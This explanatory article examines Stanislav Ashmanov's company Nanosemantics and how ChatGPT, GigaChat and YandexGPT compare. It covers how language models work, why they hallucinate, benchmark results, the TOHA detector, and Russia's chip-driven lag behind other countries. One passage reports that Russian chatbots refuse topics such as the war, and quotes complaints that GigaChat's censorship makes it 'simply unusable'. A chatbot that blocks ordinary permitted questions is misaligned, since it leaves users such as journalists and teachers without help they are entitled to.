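# Stanislav Ashmanov on ChatGPT, large language models and Russian alternatives such as GigaChat and YandexGPT

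## Who Stanislav Ashmanov is and which chatbots are in question

Stanislav Ashmanov is a Russian programmer and entrepreneur who has led Nanosemantics, a company that builds chatbots and speech technology. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two Russian firms far larger than Nanosemantics soon followed, the bank Sber with GigaChat and the internet company Yandex with YandexGPT. All three systems use large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training enables them to write and answer questions. When ChatGPT came out, Nanosemantics had already been selling chatbots for well over a decade, most of that time using quite different methods.

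According to *Stanislav Ashmanov*, a profile on The Org, a site that collects company organisation charts, Ashmanov started out in 2013 as a developer at a firm called Lexy. From 2015 to 2018 they were co-founder of Ashmanov Neural Networks, a machine-learning company, and chief executive of Nanosemantics. In 2018 they became founding president of the SOVA Foundation. They have a mathematics degree from Moscow State University, where they studied from 2009 to 2015. The profile is undated and still lists them as chief executive at the top, but its text dates that job to 2015–2018, so it is uncertain whether Ashmanov runs Nanosemantics in late 2026.

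Stanislav Ashmanov is easily confused with two other people who share his surname. Igor Ashmanov, born in 1962, founded Nanosemantics in 2005 with the entrepreneur Natalya Kaspersky. He had earlier led work on the spell checker in the Russian edition of Microsoft Office and helped to run the web portal Rambler, and he is much better known than Stanislav. A search for "Ashmanov" and artificial intelligence quickly leads to Igor. Накануне.RU's *Ашманов*, for instance, gives only the surname in its headline, but it is an interview with Igor about blocked websites, deepfakes and Russia's chances of catching up with the United States in AI. The other is Igor's father, the mathematician Stanislav Alexandrovich Ashmanov, who died in 1994. Moscow State University's *Профессор кафедры ИО* lists him as a professor there from 1988.

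Stanislav Ashmanov may well have assessed ChatGPT, GigaChat or YandexGPT publicly, but no dated interview, column or press comment in which he does so has come to light. Igor's opinions cannot substitute for his, since people involved with the same company can disagree about its field.

### What Nanosemantics sells

Most of the company's customers are other companies and institutions. It sells customer-service chatbots, software that converts speech to text and text to speech, and systems that analyse images. It lists projects for the bank VTB, the telephone operators MTS and Beeline, the Ministry of Health, and Sberbank (now called Sber).

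In one project from June 2026, Nanosemantics connected its speech recognition and speech synthesis to the anti-fraud system of Energobank, a regional bank in Tatarstan with 28 offices, according to *«Наносемантика» внедрила речевые технологии в антифрод-систему АКБ «Энергобанк»* (2026), a report on the Russian technology news site CNews. When such a system flags a suspicious payment, contact centre staff traditionally have to find out quickly whether the customer made it. Speech technology can automate part of this work. Synthesis reads a prepared question aloud, and recognition turns the customer's reply into text that the bank's software can act on. In principle, none of this requires a program that can write freely. A short list of questions and a reliable way to tell "yes, that was me" from "no" would be enough for much of it.

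Reliable speech recognition is the hard part, since people answer the phone in cars and on the street. When Nanosemantics presented its recognition software in 2021, it reported over 82% accuracy on noisy recordings. That figure is old, comes from the vendor, and may not apply to what Energobank bought. Still, it shows why a bank would want customers to be able to reach a human.

In August 2026 Nanosemantics added a product called Quorum, which transcribes business meetings, draws up minutes and analyses what people said. CNews' *«Наносемантика» представила корпоративную платформу Quorum* (2026) describes it as running entirely on the customer's own infrastructure, so that recordings never leave it. The company's pitch is that employees often spend up to half the length of a meeting writing it up, and that cloud transcription services put confidential information at risk. The concern about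 confidentiality is relevant to anything Nanosemantics might say about ChatGPT, which is a foreign cloud service.

### From scripts to language models

The company's early chatbots, which it called "infs", were of an older, scripted kind. People write a scripted chatbot's answers in advance, along with patterns that decide which answer a question will trigger. If a bank customer types "Why has the bank blocked my card?", a rule might look for some form of "block" near some form of "card" and reply with a paragraph that the bank's staff have approved. If the customer writes "my plastic stopped working" and nobody foresaw that phrase, the rule does not match, and the bot replies with something like "Please rephrase your question." Patterns are harder to write in Russian than in English, because Russian nouns, adjectives and verbs change their endings and a pattern has to catch all the forms.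 Nanosemantics developed its own programming language, Dialog Language, for writing such conversations.

Bots of this sort could be popular. In 2009 the company opened a website, iii.ru, where visitors made and trained their own infs, and over several years they created more than 2.3 million. For Ford's Russian branch it built one to promote the Kuga, a car model. That inf held 47,774 conversations in its first two months, the longest of them lasting three hours and ten minutes. Over the year of the campaign, 28.6% of the people who placed advance orders had talked to it. (This does not mean that the inf sold them the car. Someone about to buy a Kuga has more reason than most to ask about one.)

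Language models do not use prepared answers. In a 2023 overview of the field, the Russian consultancy B1 describes neural networks as layers of simple units, with each layer passing its results to the next. Numbers called parameters set the strength of the connections between units. A large model has billions of parameters, and training consists of adjusting them.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The bank has blocked my", it might give "card" a probability of 0.6 and "account" 0.3, with the remainder spread thinly over thousands of others. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again for the token after that. It goes on in this way until it produces a special token that marks the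 end. Written out, the probability of a text of *n* tokens is a product:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first token, and the bar means "given". Training uses the same formula on text that people have already written. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Nobody writes a rule about blocked cards, but a network trained to predict text about banks ends up with parameters that reflect a good deal about how banks work and how people complain about them.

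The transformer made this practical. *How Russia is losing the AI race*, an article by the Russian business news outlet The Bell, explains that earlier networks processed text word by word and could "forget" the beginning of a long passage, whereas a transformer processes the entire context at once. It does this through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network calculates how relevant the other tokens are, turns those scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from the other tokens according to the weights. So when a customer mentions a card in the first sentence and asks "when will it work again?" in the fifth, the token "it" can draw directly on "card". The Bell's description is slightly simplified, because a model that generates text can use only the text that is already there, and only a limited amount of it at a time.

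A model trained only to predict text might well continue a customer's complaint with another complaint instead of answering it, since that is what often follows on an internet forum. To make the model behave like a chatbot, developers train it further on examples of good replies, and commonly on people's judgements of which of two replies is better.

A scripted bot can misread a question or give an outdated answer, but it cannot give an interest rate that nobody typed in. A language model easily handles "my plastic stopped working", but it can also produce a hallucination, a plausible but false statement, because no step in its basic loop checks the text against the facts. Developers can add external checks, such as having the system look up documents before it answers.

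In practice companies mix the approaches. Nanosemantics' main platform, DialogOS, combines scripts written in its own language with neural modules that interpret what the user has said. A network can then recognise a question about a blocked card however the customer phrases it, while a person still writes the reply, a compromise that suits a bank. A company that has spent years keeping bots on script knows how an uncontrolled answer can harm a client, but that experience alone doesn't show how often a given model, such as ChatGPT, will produce one.

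### ChatGPT, GigaChat and YandexGPT

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Sber opened a closed test of GigaChat to invited users in April 2023, and Yandex introduced YandexGPT in May, so both followed ChatGPT by about half a year. The Russian firms did not build their language models from nothing in that time, but ChatGPT did influence their work. According to The Bell, Russian companies began to explore language models seriously after its success, when developers concluded that the future lay in general text generation instead of separate models for separate tasks. Two market sources told the outlet that Sber greatly increased its spending on chatbots in response, but neither gave a figure.

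The product names are imprecise. "GigaChat" means both a chatbot and the family of models behind it. "YandexGPT" is a family of models that most people use through Yandex's assistant Alice, now called Alice AI. "ChatGPT" is a service whose underlying models OpenAI has repeatedly replaced. Someone who said in the spring of 2023 that "GigaChat is worse than ChatGPT" would have been comparing a closed test with a product a few months old, and neither is available today in that form.

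Features change along with the models. www1.ru's *GigaChat Started Remembering Users* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Sber gave GigaChat a long-term memory, so that it can take account of a user's profession or habits in later conversations. Sber presented this as a first step towards a personal assistant. Such memory doesn't usually require retraining the model. The service stores a few facts and adds them to the text the model receives with the next question. This alone may lead GigaChat to answer the same question differently than it did before March 2026.

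Sber chose to build its own model from scratch, a decision that Anton Frolov, the bank's head of generative AI, discussed in an interview with TNGlobal, a technology news site. The interviewer treated it as common knowledge that many Russian companies use Chinese open-source models in their own products. Such models are often called open-weight because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own computers. This is important for a firm the size of Nanosemantics, which can offer a client a language model without training one or renting one from Sber or Yandex.

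### What a Russian chatbot developer stands to gain

Ashmanov's background is a reason to listen to them on these systems. Someone who has run a company that makes bots for banks will know where such projects go wrong and will probably be harder to impress with a demonstration than most journalists. That background also gives Ashmanov a stake in what customers and officials conclude about these systems.

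Nanosemantics has built much of its business around being Russian. In March 2022 its speech recognition software entered the state register of Russian programs, a listing that helps a product in public purchasing. The company belongs to an association of domestic software developers, and its neural network library, PuzzleLib, runs on Russian Elbrus processors and the Russian operating system Astra Linux. In 2019 Nanosemantics was reported to be joining SOVA, an open platform for voice assistants with 300 million roubles (then about $4.6 million) from the state-backed National Technology Initiative. Ashmanov had started to lead a foundation, also called SOVA, a year earlier. A company like this benefits if Russian buyers have to prefer domestic suppliers or become nervous about sending data abroad.

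The sums have also been growing. The consultancy Yakov & Partners (2023) estimated that companies in Russia earned 30–50 billion roubles in 2022 from selling AI solutions to other businesses. It also gave an upside scenario, rather than a forecast, in which growth of about 50% a year could bring this to 300–600 billion by 2028. Even if sales fall well short of that, a rule about who may sell to ministries and banks would shift a lot of money.

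Ashmanov won't necessarily praise everything Russian, though, because Nanosemantics may deal with Yandex and Sber as customers, partners and rivals. Yakov & Partners named the two as the major technology companies developing their own generative models and solutions based on them, and a bank that buys a ready-made assistant from either has less need of Nanosemantics. But Sberbank is also on Nanosemantics' list of clients, and Yandex is a long-standing partner. Ashmanov could therefore criticise GigaChat as a competitor or praise it in the hope of more work from Sber.

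Ashmanov's commercial interests affect how much a reader should accept on his word alone, though they don't make his claims false. His explanation of why language models make things up requires little trust, because anyone can check it against how the models work. A claim that Russian models are good enough for Russian banks requires much more, because it depends on the task, the version and what counts as good enough, and the person making it may be selling the alternative. Remarks that go against his company's interests deserve extra weight. If he advised a Russian client to use a foreign model, or to buy from Yandex instead of Nanosemantics, commercial motives would be unlikely to explain the advice.

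## How far ChatGPT and similar models can be trusted

No dated statement by Stanislav Ashmanov has been found on hallucinations or on whether language models reason. Other critics, in Russia and elsewhere, often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the models sometimes get things wrong, that they cannot detect their own errors, and that they do not reason at all and only produce text that looks like reasoning. Kouzminov and Kruchinskaia (2024) came close to the third and boldest claim in *The Evaluation of GenAI Capabilities to Implement Professional Tasks*, where they wrote that such models "cannot explain and prove".

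None of these claims implies the others. An accountant who can reason may still get a sum wrong when tired, and a pocket calculator gets sums right without understanding them.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper OpenAI published in 2025, blames hallucinations on the way developers train and test the models. According to *Why Do AI Models Hallucinate?*, ForkLog's news report on the paper, the researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation. It confidently gave three different titles, all of them wrong. When asked for his birthday, it gave three wrong dates.

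Language models make false statements partly because they are first trained on human-written text that doesn't mark which statements are false. Labels would help with only some kinds of fact. OpenAI's researchers compare the problem to sorting photographs of pets. Given millions of labelled pictures, a program will learn to tell cats from dogs, but however advanced it is, it will keep making mistakes when sorting them by the animal's birthday, because a photograph doesn't show when the animal was born. A language model can learn spelling because the same patterns recur in millions of sentences. The birthday of a little-known researcher may appear once or never, and the model can't work it out from the rest of the text. It still writes a date, because it has learned that one usually follows "was born on".

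Developers train models further after this stage, and could in principle teach them to write "I don't know". The researchers argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If it guesses, its expected score is

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

and if it admits that it doesn't know, its score is 0. So it should guess. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs a point. The expected score from guessing becomes

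0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4

and the model does better by declining. More generally, if a wrong answer costs *c* points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of nine points it is 90%.

Even a guess that is almost certainly wrong can raise a model's score when a test doesn't penalize errors. A random guess at a birthday is right about one time in 365. On 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about ten points and make about 3,640 false statements. A model that always declined to answer would score zero and rank below it. The researchers think that adding a few new tests for uncertainty won't change much while the main ones still reward lucky guesses. A company choosing a chatbot can write its own test and set the penalty for a wrong answer according to the harm it would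 do to the business.

OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models is good evidence that language models have some information about their own errors, though it isn't a clean experiment, because the two models differ in other ways. The older one, o4-mini, gave slightly more right answers than GPT-5 but far more wrong ones, so GPT-5 must have declined to answer much more often. If GPT-5 had declined at random, its right answers should have fallen by about the same proportion as its wrong ones, but they hardly fell. It seems to have declined mostly where it would have been wrong. How much of a model's information about its errors reaches the user depends partly on how developers train it.

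Users can easily do some checking themselves by asking the same question several times in separate conversations. If the chatbot gives three different titles for one dissertation, it is probably making them up. This check fails when the model repeats the same mistake each time.

### Error rates on professional questions

How often models make mistakes depends heavily on the questions. Kouzminov and Kruchinskaia, of HSE University in Moscow, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Sber's GigaChat Pro on more than 13,000 original questions in economics, law and education. Specialists wrote the questions, and other experts, including a psychometrician, checked them. The experts also labeled each question as easy if more than 70% of undergraduates could solve it, and difficult if fewer than 30% could. They used Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme for classifying learning goals, to mark whether the question required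 remembering a theory, understanding how it relates to a practical task, or applying it.

GPT-4 answered 46% of the questions correctly and GigaChat Pro 38%. Having the models write out their reasoning before answering, a technique known as chain of thought, didn't help. GPT-4 then scored 45% and GigaChat Pro 34%.

| Correct answers (%) | GPT-4, easy | GPT-4, difficult | GigaChat Pro, easy | GigaChat Pro, difficult |
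|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a theory | 54.4 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 40.3 |
| Understanding how it relates to a task | 52.7 | 40.8 | 43.3 | 31.7 |
| Applying it | 49.2 | 44.3 | 41.9 | 33.7 |

If the difficulty labels are right, both models did worse than undergraduates on easy questions and better on difficult ones. Each step up in difficulty lowered a model's chance of a correct answer by only four or five percentage points. Question format had a much larger effect, with the chance falling by 23 to 41 points on questions the study calls "multiple choice", which probably means those with several correct options.

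A manager who sees a junior lawyer handle a hard question about contracts can reasonably assume that the lawyer knows the basics, but it was unsafe to assume the same of GPT-4. Kouzminov and Kruchinskaia similarly describe an assistant whose employer knows that errors will occur but not whether they will be in routine or complex tasks. They concluded that neither model was fit for professional work without a specialist's supervision.

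The study has weaknesses. The researchers kept every question secret so that none could leak into the models' training data. This was sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions were fair. The researchers set the models' "temperature", which controls how random the output is, to 1, the top of the scale they describe, although they note that lower values suit factual answers. This may have lowered both models' scores. They also thank SberDevices, a company in the Sber group, for the opportunity to run the experiment, though the results are not favorable to GigaChat.

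The main limitation now is the study's age. By the time it came out in late 2024, two newer models, OpenAI's o1 and GigaChat MAX, had already scored 51% and 49% in a less rigorous run of the same test. Models have improved a great deal since then, so 46% is not a good estimate of ChatGPT's accuracy in 2026.

A better model can still give an answer that is outdated rather than invented. It learned from text written before its training ended, so it may correctly repeat a deposit rate that a bank offered two years ago. The model needs the current rate, because an honest estimate of its own uncertainty might not reveal the problem.

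### Supplying documents and checking the answers

Developers commonly supply such information through retrieval-augmented generation. When a customer asks a bank's chatbot what a one-year deposit pays, the system searches the bank's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the question. The model then writes its answer using text that includes the current rates. The bank can update the answer by changing a document, without retraining the model. An employee can also check the reply against the passage, which is much easier than checking a claim generated from the model's parameters alone.

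A model that answers from retrieved documents is only as reliable as those documents. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which writes summaries above search results, cited as fact an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in a Harvard journal on misinformation, opens with this example. A bank that searches only its own approved documents should avoid this kind of error, but its model could still repeat outdated prices from an old list that nobody deleted.

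The model may also depart from a sound document. In August 2026 the Russian research university Skoltech (2026) announced TOHA, a method its researchers had developed with Sber to detect this. TOHA treats the model's attention weights, which link each token to the others, as a graph, a network of points and links. It then calculates how far the answer's part of the graph differs in structure from the supplied documents' part. A model has many attention "heads", each of which calculates its own weights, and in some of them a larger difference consistently goes with answers that the documents do not support. A small set of labelled examples is enough to find these heads, and the method can then score new answers without a separately trained detector.

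The researchers tested TOHA on question answering and summarisation, where it matched or beat existing methods on several benchmarks. It did about as well as SelfCheckGPT, which has the model answer several times and compares the answers, a more systematic version of asking the same question three times. TOHA needs much less computation because it works from a single answer. Sber has added it to SIRIN, an open-source library for people building corporate assistants.

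TOHA can only check whether an answer follows from the documents, so an answer that faithfully repeats an April Fool's article should pass. The method also needs the model's internal attention weights. A company can read these in an open-weight model on its own computers, but OpenAI does not provide them to ChatGPT's customers. This gives a firm like Nanosemantics a practical reason to run models locally.

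Skoltech's announcement gives no error rates, which a bank would need. For example, if 50 of 1,000 answers had no support in the documents, a detector that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones would flag 40 bad answers and 95 good ones. Staff would have to review 135 answers, and ten bad ones would still reach customers. The method as Skoltech describes it detects unsupported answers but doesn't correct them, although Sergey Ryabov, who directs AI transformation at Sberbank, said the technology makes a model correct its inaccuracies independently.

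TOHA's success is further evidence against the claim that models cannot know when they err. If a program can detect signs of an unsupported answer in a model's internal calculations, the model contains that information even when its reply gives no hint of it. Still, a confident tone is little evidence that an answer is correct, and no available method catches every error.

### Whether the models reason

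Critics have long argued that nobody can verify a neural network's conclusions because it doesn't show how it reached them. In 2023 they could also point to many examples of ChatGPT failing at elementary logic. Both criticisms were reasonable at the time, and the HSE finding that chain of thought did not improve the scores fitted them well.

Results in competition mathematics are hard to reconcile with the claim that models do not reason. In 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with a search for proofs, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their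 proofs in ordinary language.

Copying from the training data is a poor explanation, because the Olympiad sets new problems every year. Generating attempts until the checker accepts one would not be enough either, because there are far too many possible proofs for blind trial and error. The model has to propose steps that are likely to lead to a proof. Philosophers can still dispute whether this counts as reasoning, or whether the model understands anything. But the prediction that these systems "cannot explain and prove" has failed. It was a judgement on models such as GPT-4 and GigaChat Pro, and should be applied only to them.

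Reasoning doesn't make a chatbot reliable, though. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can reject invalid proofs. No such program exists for legal advice or for a reply to a customer with a frozen bank account, so the reader can receive a flawed argument that looks just like a sound one. Reasoning also can't supply missing facts. A model that can solve Olympiad problems still can't deduce a particular bank's current deposit rate, so it has to look it up or tell the user that it doesn't have the figure.

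## How good GigaChat and YandexGPT are

No dated judgement of GigaChat or YandexGPT by Stanislav Ashmanov has been found, so the accuracy of his views on them can't be assessed. At least one press report on Russian chatbots quotes a different Ashmanov, Igor. In May 2024, according to The Moscow Times (2024), Igor criticised Alexander Kraynov, who directs AI development at Yandex, for exposing children to conflicting accounts of the killings in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. "The child should have one answer," he said. His complaint is about what a chatbot may tell children and has little to do with how well it works.

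People who call a chatbot good may mean that its Russian reads naturally, that its facts are right, that it can solve hard problems, or just that many people use it. A chatbot can write faultless Russian and still give the wrong year for a battle. So GigaChat may be as good as ChatGPT in one of these senses but not in another.

### How Sber builds GigaChat

In *GigaChat Family* (2025), a conference paper, GigaChat's developers describe how they trained a small version from scratch and released it as an open-weight model. It is a "mixture of experts". In an ordinary network, every token passes through all the parameters. Here most layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The small GigaChat has 64 experts for the router to choose from and two more that always run. Roughly, such a layer computes

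y = S₁(x) + S₂(x) + Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where x is the layer's input for one token, S₁ and S₂ are the experts that always run, and the sum covers only the experts that the router picked, each multiplied by the router's score gᵢ. The model has 20 billion parameters but uses only about 3.3 billion of them for any one token. The developers found that it trained twice as fast as an ordinary model of comparable size and answered with 40% less delay. The saving is in calculation and not in memory, since all 20 billion parameters still have to be loaded.

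The developers call GigaChat a model designed for Russian, yet about 64% of the web text they trained it on was English and only 26% Russian. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is more clearly designed for Russian. A tokenizer made mainly for English tends to split Russian words into many short tokens, and each extra token requires another round of calculation and takes up some of the model's limited context. The team built more than a hundred candidate tokenizers and looked for the one that produced the longest tokens on average in Russian, programming code and other kinds of text.

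The developers also changed how the model learns from pairs of good and bad replies. The usual method, direct preference optimisation, rewards a model for widening the gap in probability between the two. A model can do that by making both replies less likely, as long as the bad one falls further, and the lost probability then goes to other replies that nobody has judged. The developers blamed this focus on the gap for hallucinations and instability, so they gave the good reply more weight in the formula. A score for recognising helpful behaviour rose modestly, from 0.78 to 0.83, and the model's overall result in Russian hardly changed.

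These details concern the small open model. Sber's commercial models, Lite, Pro and MAX, are proprietary, and the developers acknowledge that outsiders cannot replicate their results because the training data is closed. They still criticise a competitor, YandexGPT, for a lack of transparency about its training methods and architecture, which is reasonable but applies in part to GigaChat MAX as well. They also complain that Yandex did not train it fully on Russian texts, which is odd given that their own training set contains more than twice as much English as Russian.

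### What the Russian tests show

Russian developers commonly compare models on MERA, a set of Russian-language tests with a public leaderboard. One of its tasks, USE, is drawn from the Russian-language paper of the Unified State Exam, which pupils take at the end of school. RWSD tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun or phrase in a sentence refers to. MaMuRAMu tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and ruModAr consists of arithmetic problems with an altered rule that the model has to infer from examples. The newest GigaChat scores found are from March 2025, and no standings from late 2026 were found.

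| MERA score (maximum 1) | Overall | USE | RWSD | MaMuRAMu | ruModAr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.852 | 0.701 | 0.835 | 0.796 | 0.942 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.682 | 0.536 | 0.788 | 0.890 | 0.919 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.677 | 0.499 | 0.612 | 0.882 | 0.718 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.675 | 0.433 | 0.627 | 0.868 | 0.707 |
| GigaChat 2 MAX | 0.670 | 0.581 | 0.642 | 0.864 | 0.963 |
| GPT-4o | 0.642 | 0.457 | 0.496 | 0.874 | 0.729 |

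On these figures Sber's best model was level with good foreign ones. It beat all of them on the school exam in Russian and was slightly behind on academic knowledge. The comparison slightly favours it, because GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had come out in the first half of 2024. MERA is also not entirely independent of Sber, since Alena Fenogenova, the first author of the paper that introduced it, helped to supervise the research for *GigaChat Family*. This could have helped Sber's model without anyone rigging the scores, because developers who know a test well can prepare a model for that kind of question.

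GigaChat had improved quickly. In July 2024, MERA's *GigaChat-Pro* (2024) listed an overall score of 0.537 for that model, and MERA's *GigaChat Lite* (2024) listed 0.504 for the smaller one. Both entries lacked some required tasks, so comparing single tests is safer. On the school exam, GigaChat-Pro scored 0.338, and its successor, GigaChat 2 Pro, scored 0.534 eight months later.

These results complicate Dubow's (2025) judgment, published in The Moscow Times in January 2025, that Russian models lagged behind American ones even in Russian. Dubow likened the first GigaChat MAX to ChatGPT-3.5, partly because it had 20 billion parameters. Parameter count is weak evidence of quality without information about the training data and method. (*GigaChat Family* gives the same size for the small open model, so Dubow may have confused the two.) Dubow may have been right about the January model, but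 by March a parameter count was not enough to support the claim.

None of this measures fluency directly, since a model can get all the spelling rules right and still write stiff prose. GigaChat's developers say they trained it to give long, pleasing replies and concede that some users will find them wordy.

GigaChat's small open model shows most clearly that a model can be good at some tasks and weak at others. On RUBQ, a set of factual questions in Russian, its later version scored 0.688, against 0.373 for the Chinese Qwen 2.5 and 0.484 for the American Llama 3.1, both of similar size. On HumanEval, which tests programming, the order was reversed, with 0.378 for GigaChat, 0.854 for Qwen and 0.683 for Llama. GigaChat would have suited a company that wanted a cheap model to answer questions about Russian geography, but Qwen or Llama would have been a much better choice for help with code.

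Factual accuracy in professional work is another matter, as GigaChat Pro's poor results in the HSE test showed.

Russian chatbots won't answer some questions. The Bell reports that they cannot discuss the war, LGBT rights or criticism of Vladimir Putin, and that Sber's separate censorship model is so strict that it makes GigaChat "simply unusable". That seems exaggerated for someone working on a spreadsheet, but it is fair for a journalist or a history teacher. Such refusals may not lower a model's test scores. GigaChat 2 MAX scored 0.948 on harmlessness, equal to people, in MERA's test of honest, helpful and harmless behaviour. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, also complained, calling Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" in May 2024 after it avoided a question about American laws.

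### Hard problems and the newest models

In 2025 GigaChat was clearly behind on hard problems. Its developers listed a lack of advanced reasoning among its limitations and named DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that works through a problem at length before answering, as an example of a model it could not match. This weakness mostly did not show in GigaChat's overall MERA score.

The 2025 criticism that GigaChat cannot reason is now out of date as a description of the product. On 10 September 2026 Sber presented GigaChat 3.5 Reasoning, which CNews describes as its new flagship, a multimodal model (one that handles more than text) with a reasoning mode. No independent scores for that mode have come to light, and Sber has yet to show that it has caught up.

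Yandex has given outsiders less to compare. On its product page *YandexGPT API*, Yandex Cloud advertises that YandexGPT 5 Pro outperforms the previous model in 67% of cases. The new model could be only slightly better in those cases, and the figure doesn't show how either version compares with ChatGPT or GigaChat. In September 2026 Yandex introduced an experimental successor, Alice AI Foundation LLM, a mixture of experts that uses 80 billion parameters at a time, which CNews calls a relatively small number. GigaChat's developers had complained about the secrecy of Yandex's architecture, and Yandex now discloses at least some of it.

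### How far behind, and why

In September 2026 the heads of this work at Sber and Yandex said publicly that Russia was behind. Herman Gref, Sber's chief executive, told the bank's GigaConf conference that Russian models trailed Chinese ones by about six months and that he feared the lag would persist, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva (2026) in *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*. *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (Business FM, 29 September 2026) reported that Gref had called developing AI in Russia very difficult under current conditions, and that Kraynov had agreed. Kraynov blamed unequal access to computing power. Business FM also reported that participants at the same security conference expected the gap to widen for that reason.

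Gref's explanation was that whoever can run the most experiments in parallel now wins. Nobody can calculate the best recipe for a language model in advance. GigaChat's developers made a hundred tokenizers to choose one, and ran several rounds of later training to pick the best result. A laboratory with ten times as many chips can test ten ideas in the time another takes to test one, and then use more chips to train a model with the idea that worked. Mixture of experts is partly a way to cope with the chip shortage, but Chinese and American developers use it too, so it gives Russia no lasting advantage.

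Sber's Anton Frolov was more optimistic in a 9 October interview with Vesti (2026), published as *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*. Frolov put the lag behind Chinese models at about six months and the lag behind the best American ones at perhaps twelve, and called it "not fatal". Frolov said the main cause was limited access to advanced chips. Following others also has an advantage, because a developer who already knows which methods worked can waste far fewer resources on dead ends.

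These numbers are hard to interpret. A year earlier, bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025) reported that industry leaders put Russia about six months behind its global competitors. If that included the Americans, the gap with them has doubled, but neither estimate came with a method. One could measure the lag by finding when a leading foreign model first reached GigaChat's current score on a test, but the answer would depend on the test. In March 2025 GigaChat 2 MAX was within about a point of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on MERA, which suggests almost no lag, since Claude had come out only a month before. In reasoning it was at least six months behind, because OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and GigaChat had nothing comparable.

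Executives rarely volunteer that their products are behind, so the admission is credible. Their explanation, a shortage of chips, deserves more caution, because it is nobody's fault at Sber or Yandex and supports a request for state help. The Bell's sources agree that hardware matters. They say that graphics processors cost $30,000–40,000 each, and more in Russia because of roundabout import routes, and that no Russian company stocked up before the war. But they also mention a late start, high interest rates, and engineers who left for better pay and more interesting work abroad, including some who went from Yandex's language-model team to OpenAI. One expert, Valery Babushkin, put Russia "about a generation and a half" behind, a much gloomier estimate than Gref's.

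Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of the presidential administration, objected at GigaConf that how people use a model matters much more than making it bigger. He is right about many customers, though the argument also suits a government that can't easily get chips. A bank can sort complaints about blocked cards with a model a year behind the best, provided it first tests the model on its own complaints, but that lag matters more to a laboratory that wants new mathematical proofs.

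### What popularity measures

Russian models do better on popularity. In June, VerKo (2026) reported in *«Алиса AI» и «ГигаЧат» обогнали ChatGPT, DeepSeek и Gemini*, on the technology site iXBT, that Alice AI and GigaChat had overtaken their foreign rivals among Russians, and that people were starting to use AI at work without waiting for their employers to provide it. The ranking's sample, question and sponsor are unknown, and any of them could change the result. For example, someone might ask Alice for the weather every morning and take a difficult contract to ChatGPT once a month. They would name Alice if asked which they use most often, both if asked which they had used that month, and probably ChatGPT if asked which they trust with important work.

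A product can also lead because it is more convenient, without being better. Alice comes with Yandex's other services, and Sber sells televisions with GigaChat built in, whereas Russians have to get around restrictions to use ChatGPT.

Blind comparisons avoid much of this problem. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, people choose between two anonymous replies to their question, so neither brand nor ease of access affects the vote. A June article in The Moscow Times (2024), which links to the Arena, put a model from the Chinese start-up 01 AI sixth in Russian and one from Zhipu AI sixteenth, both ahead of GPT-3.5. It placed GigaChat below them only "by inference". Even a direct vote would mainly measure which replies people like, and they can like a fluent answer that is wrong.

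## Access to foreign models and the case for Russian ones

No dated statement by Stanislav Ashmanov on Russians' use of foreign models or on technological sovereignty has been found. He does have a financial interest in the subject. On 4 December 2026, CNews reported that a state technology fund had left the company that develops the voice assistant platform SOVA. The founders, chiefly Natalya Kaspersky and Ashmanov, bought out the fund's stake, which had been as high as 49%.

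Other people argue for sovereignty on the grounds that foreign suppliers can cut Russia off, that they receive Russian data, that their models reflect foreign views, and that Russia can build adequate models itself.

Technological sovereignty includes the ability to keep running a model, to train one, and to decide what it says. A company may be able to keep running a model it could never have trained, or may train its own without being free to decide what it tells people about a war. A true premise may therefore support the case for only one of these abilities.

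### Whether suppliers can cut Russia off

Ivan Kopylov, a technical lead at the Russian company MWS AI, argued in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic might block Russian users once they went public. According to Верпета (2026), in *В MWS AI допустили полную блокировку россиян в ChatGPT и Claude*, he added that some corporate users of Anthropic's Claude had already run into blocks. He said both companies forbid access from Russia but don't always enforce the ban carefully.

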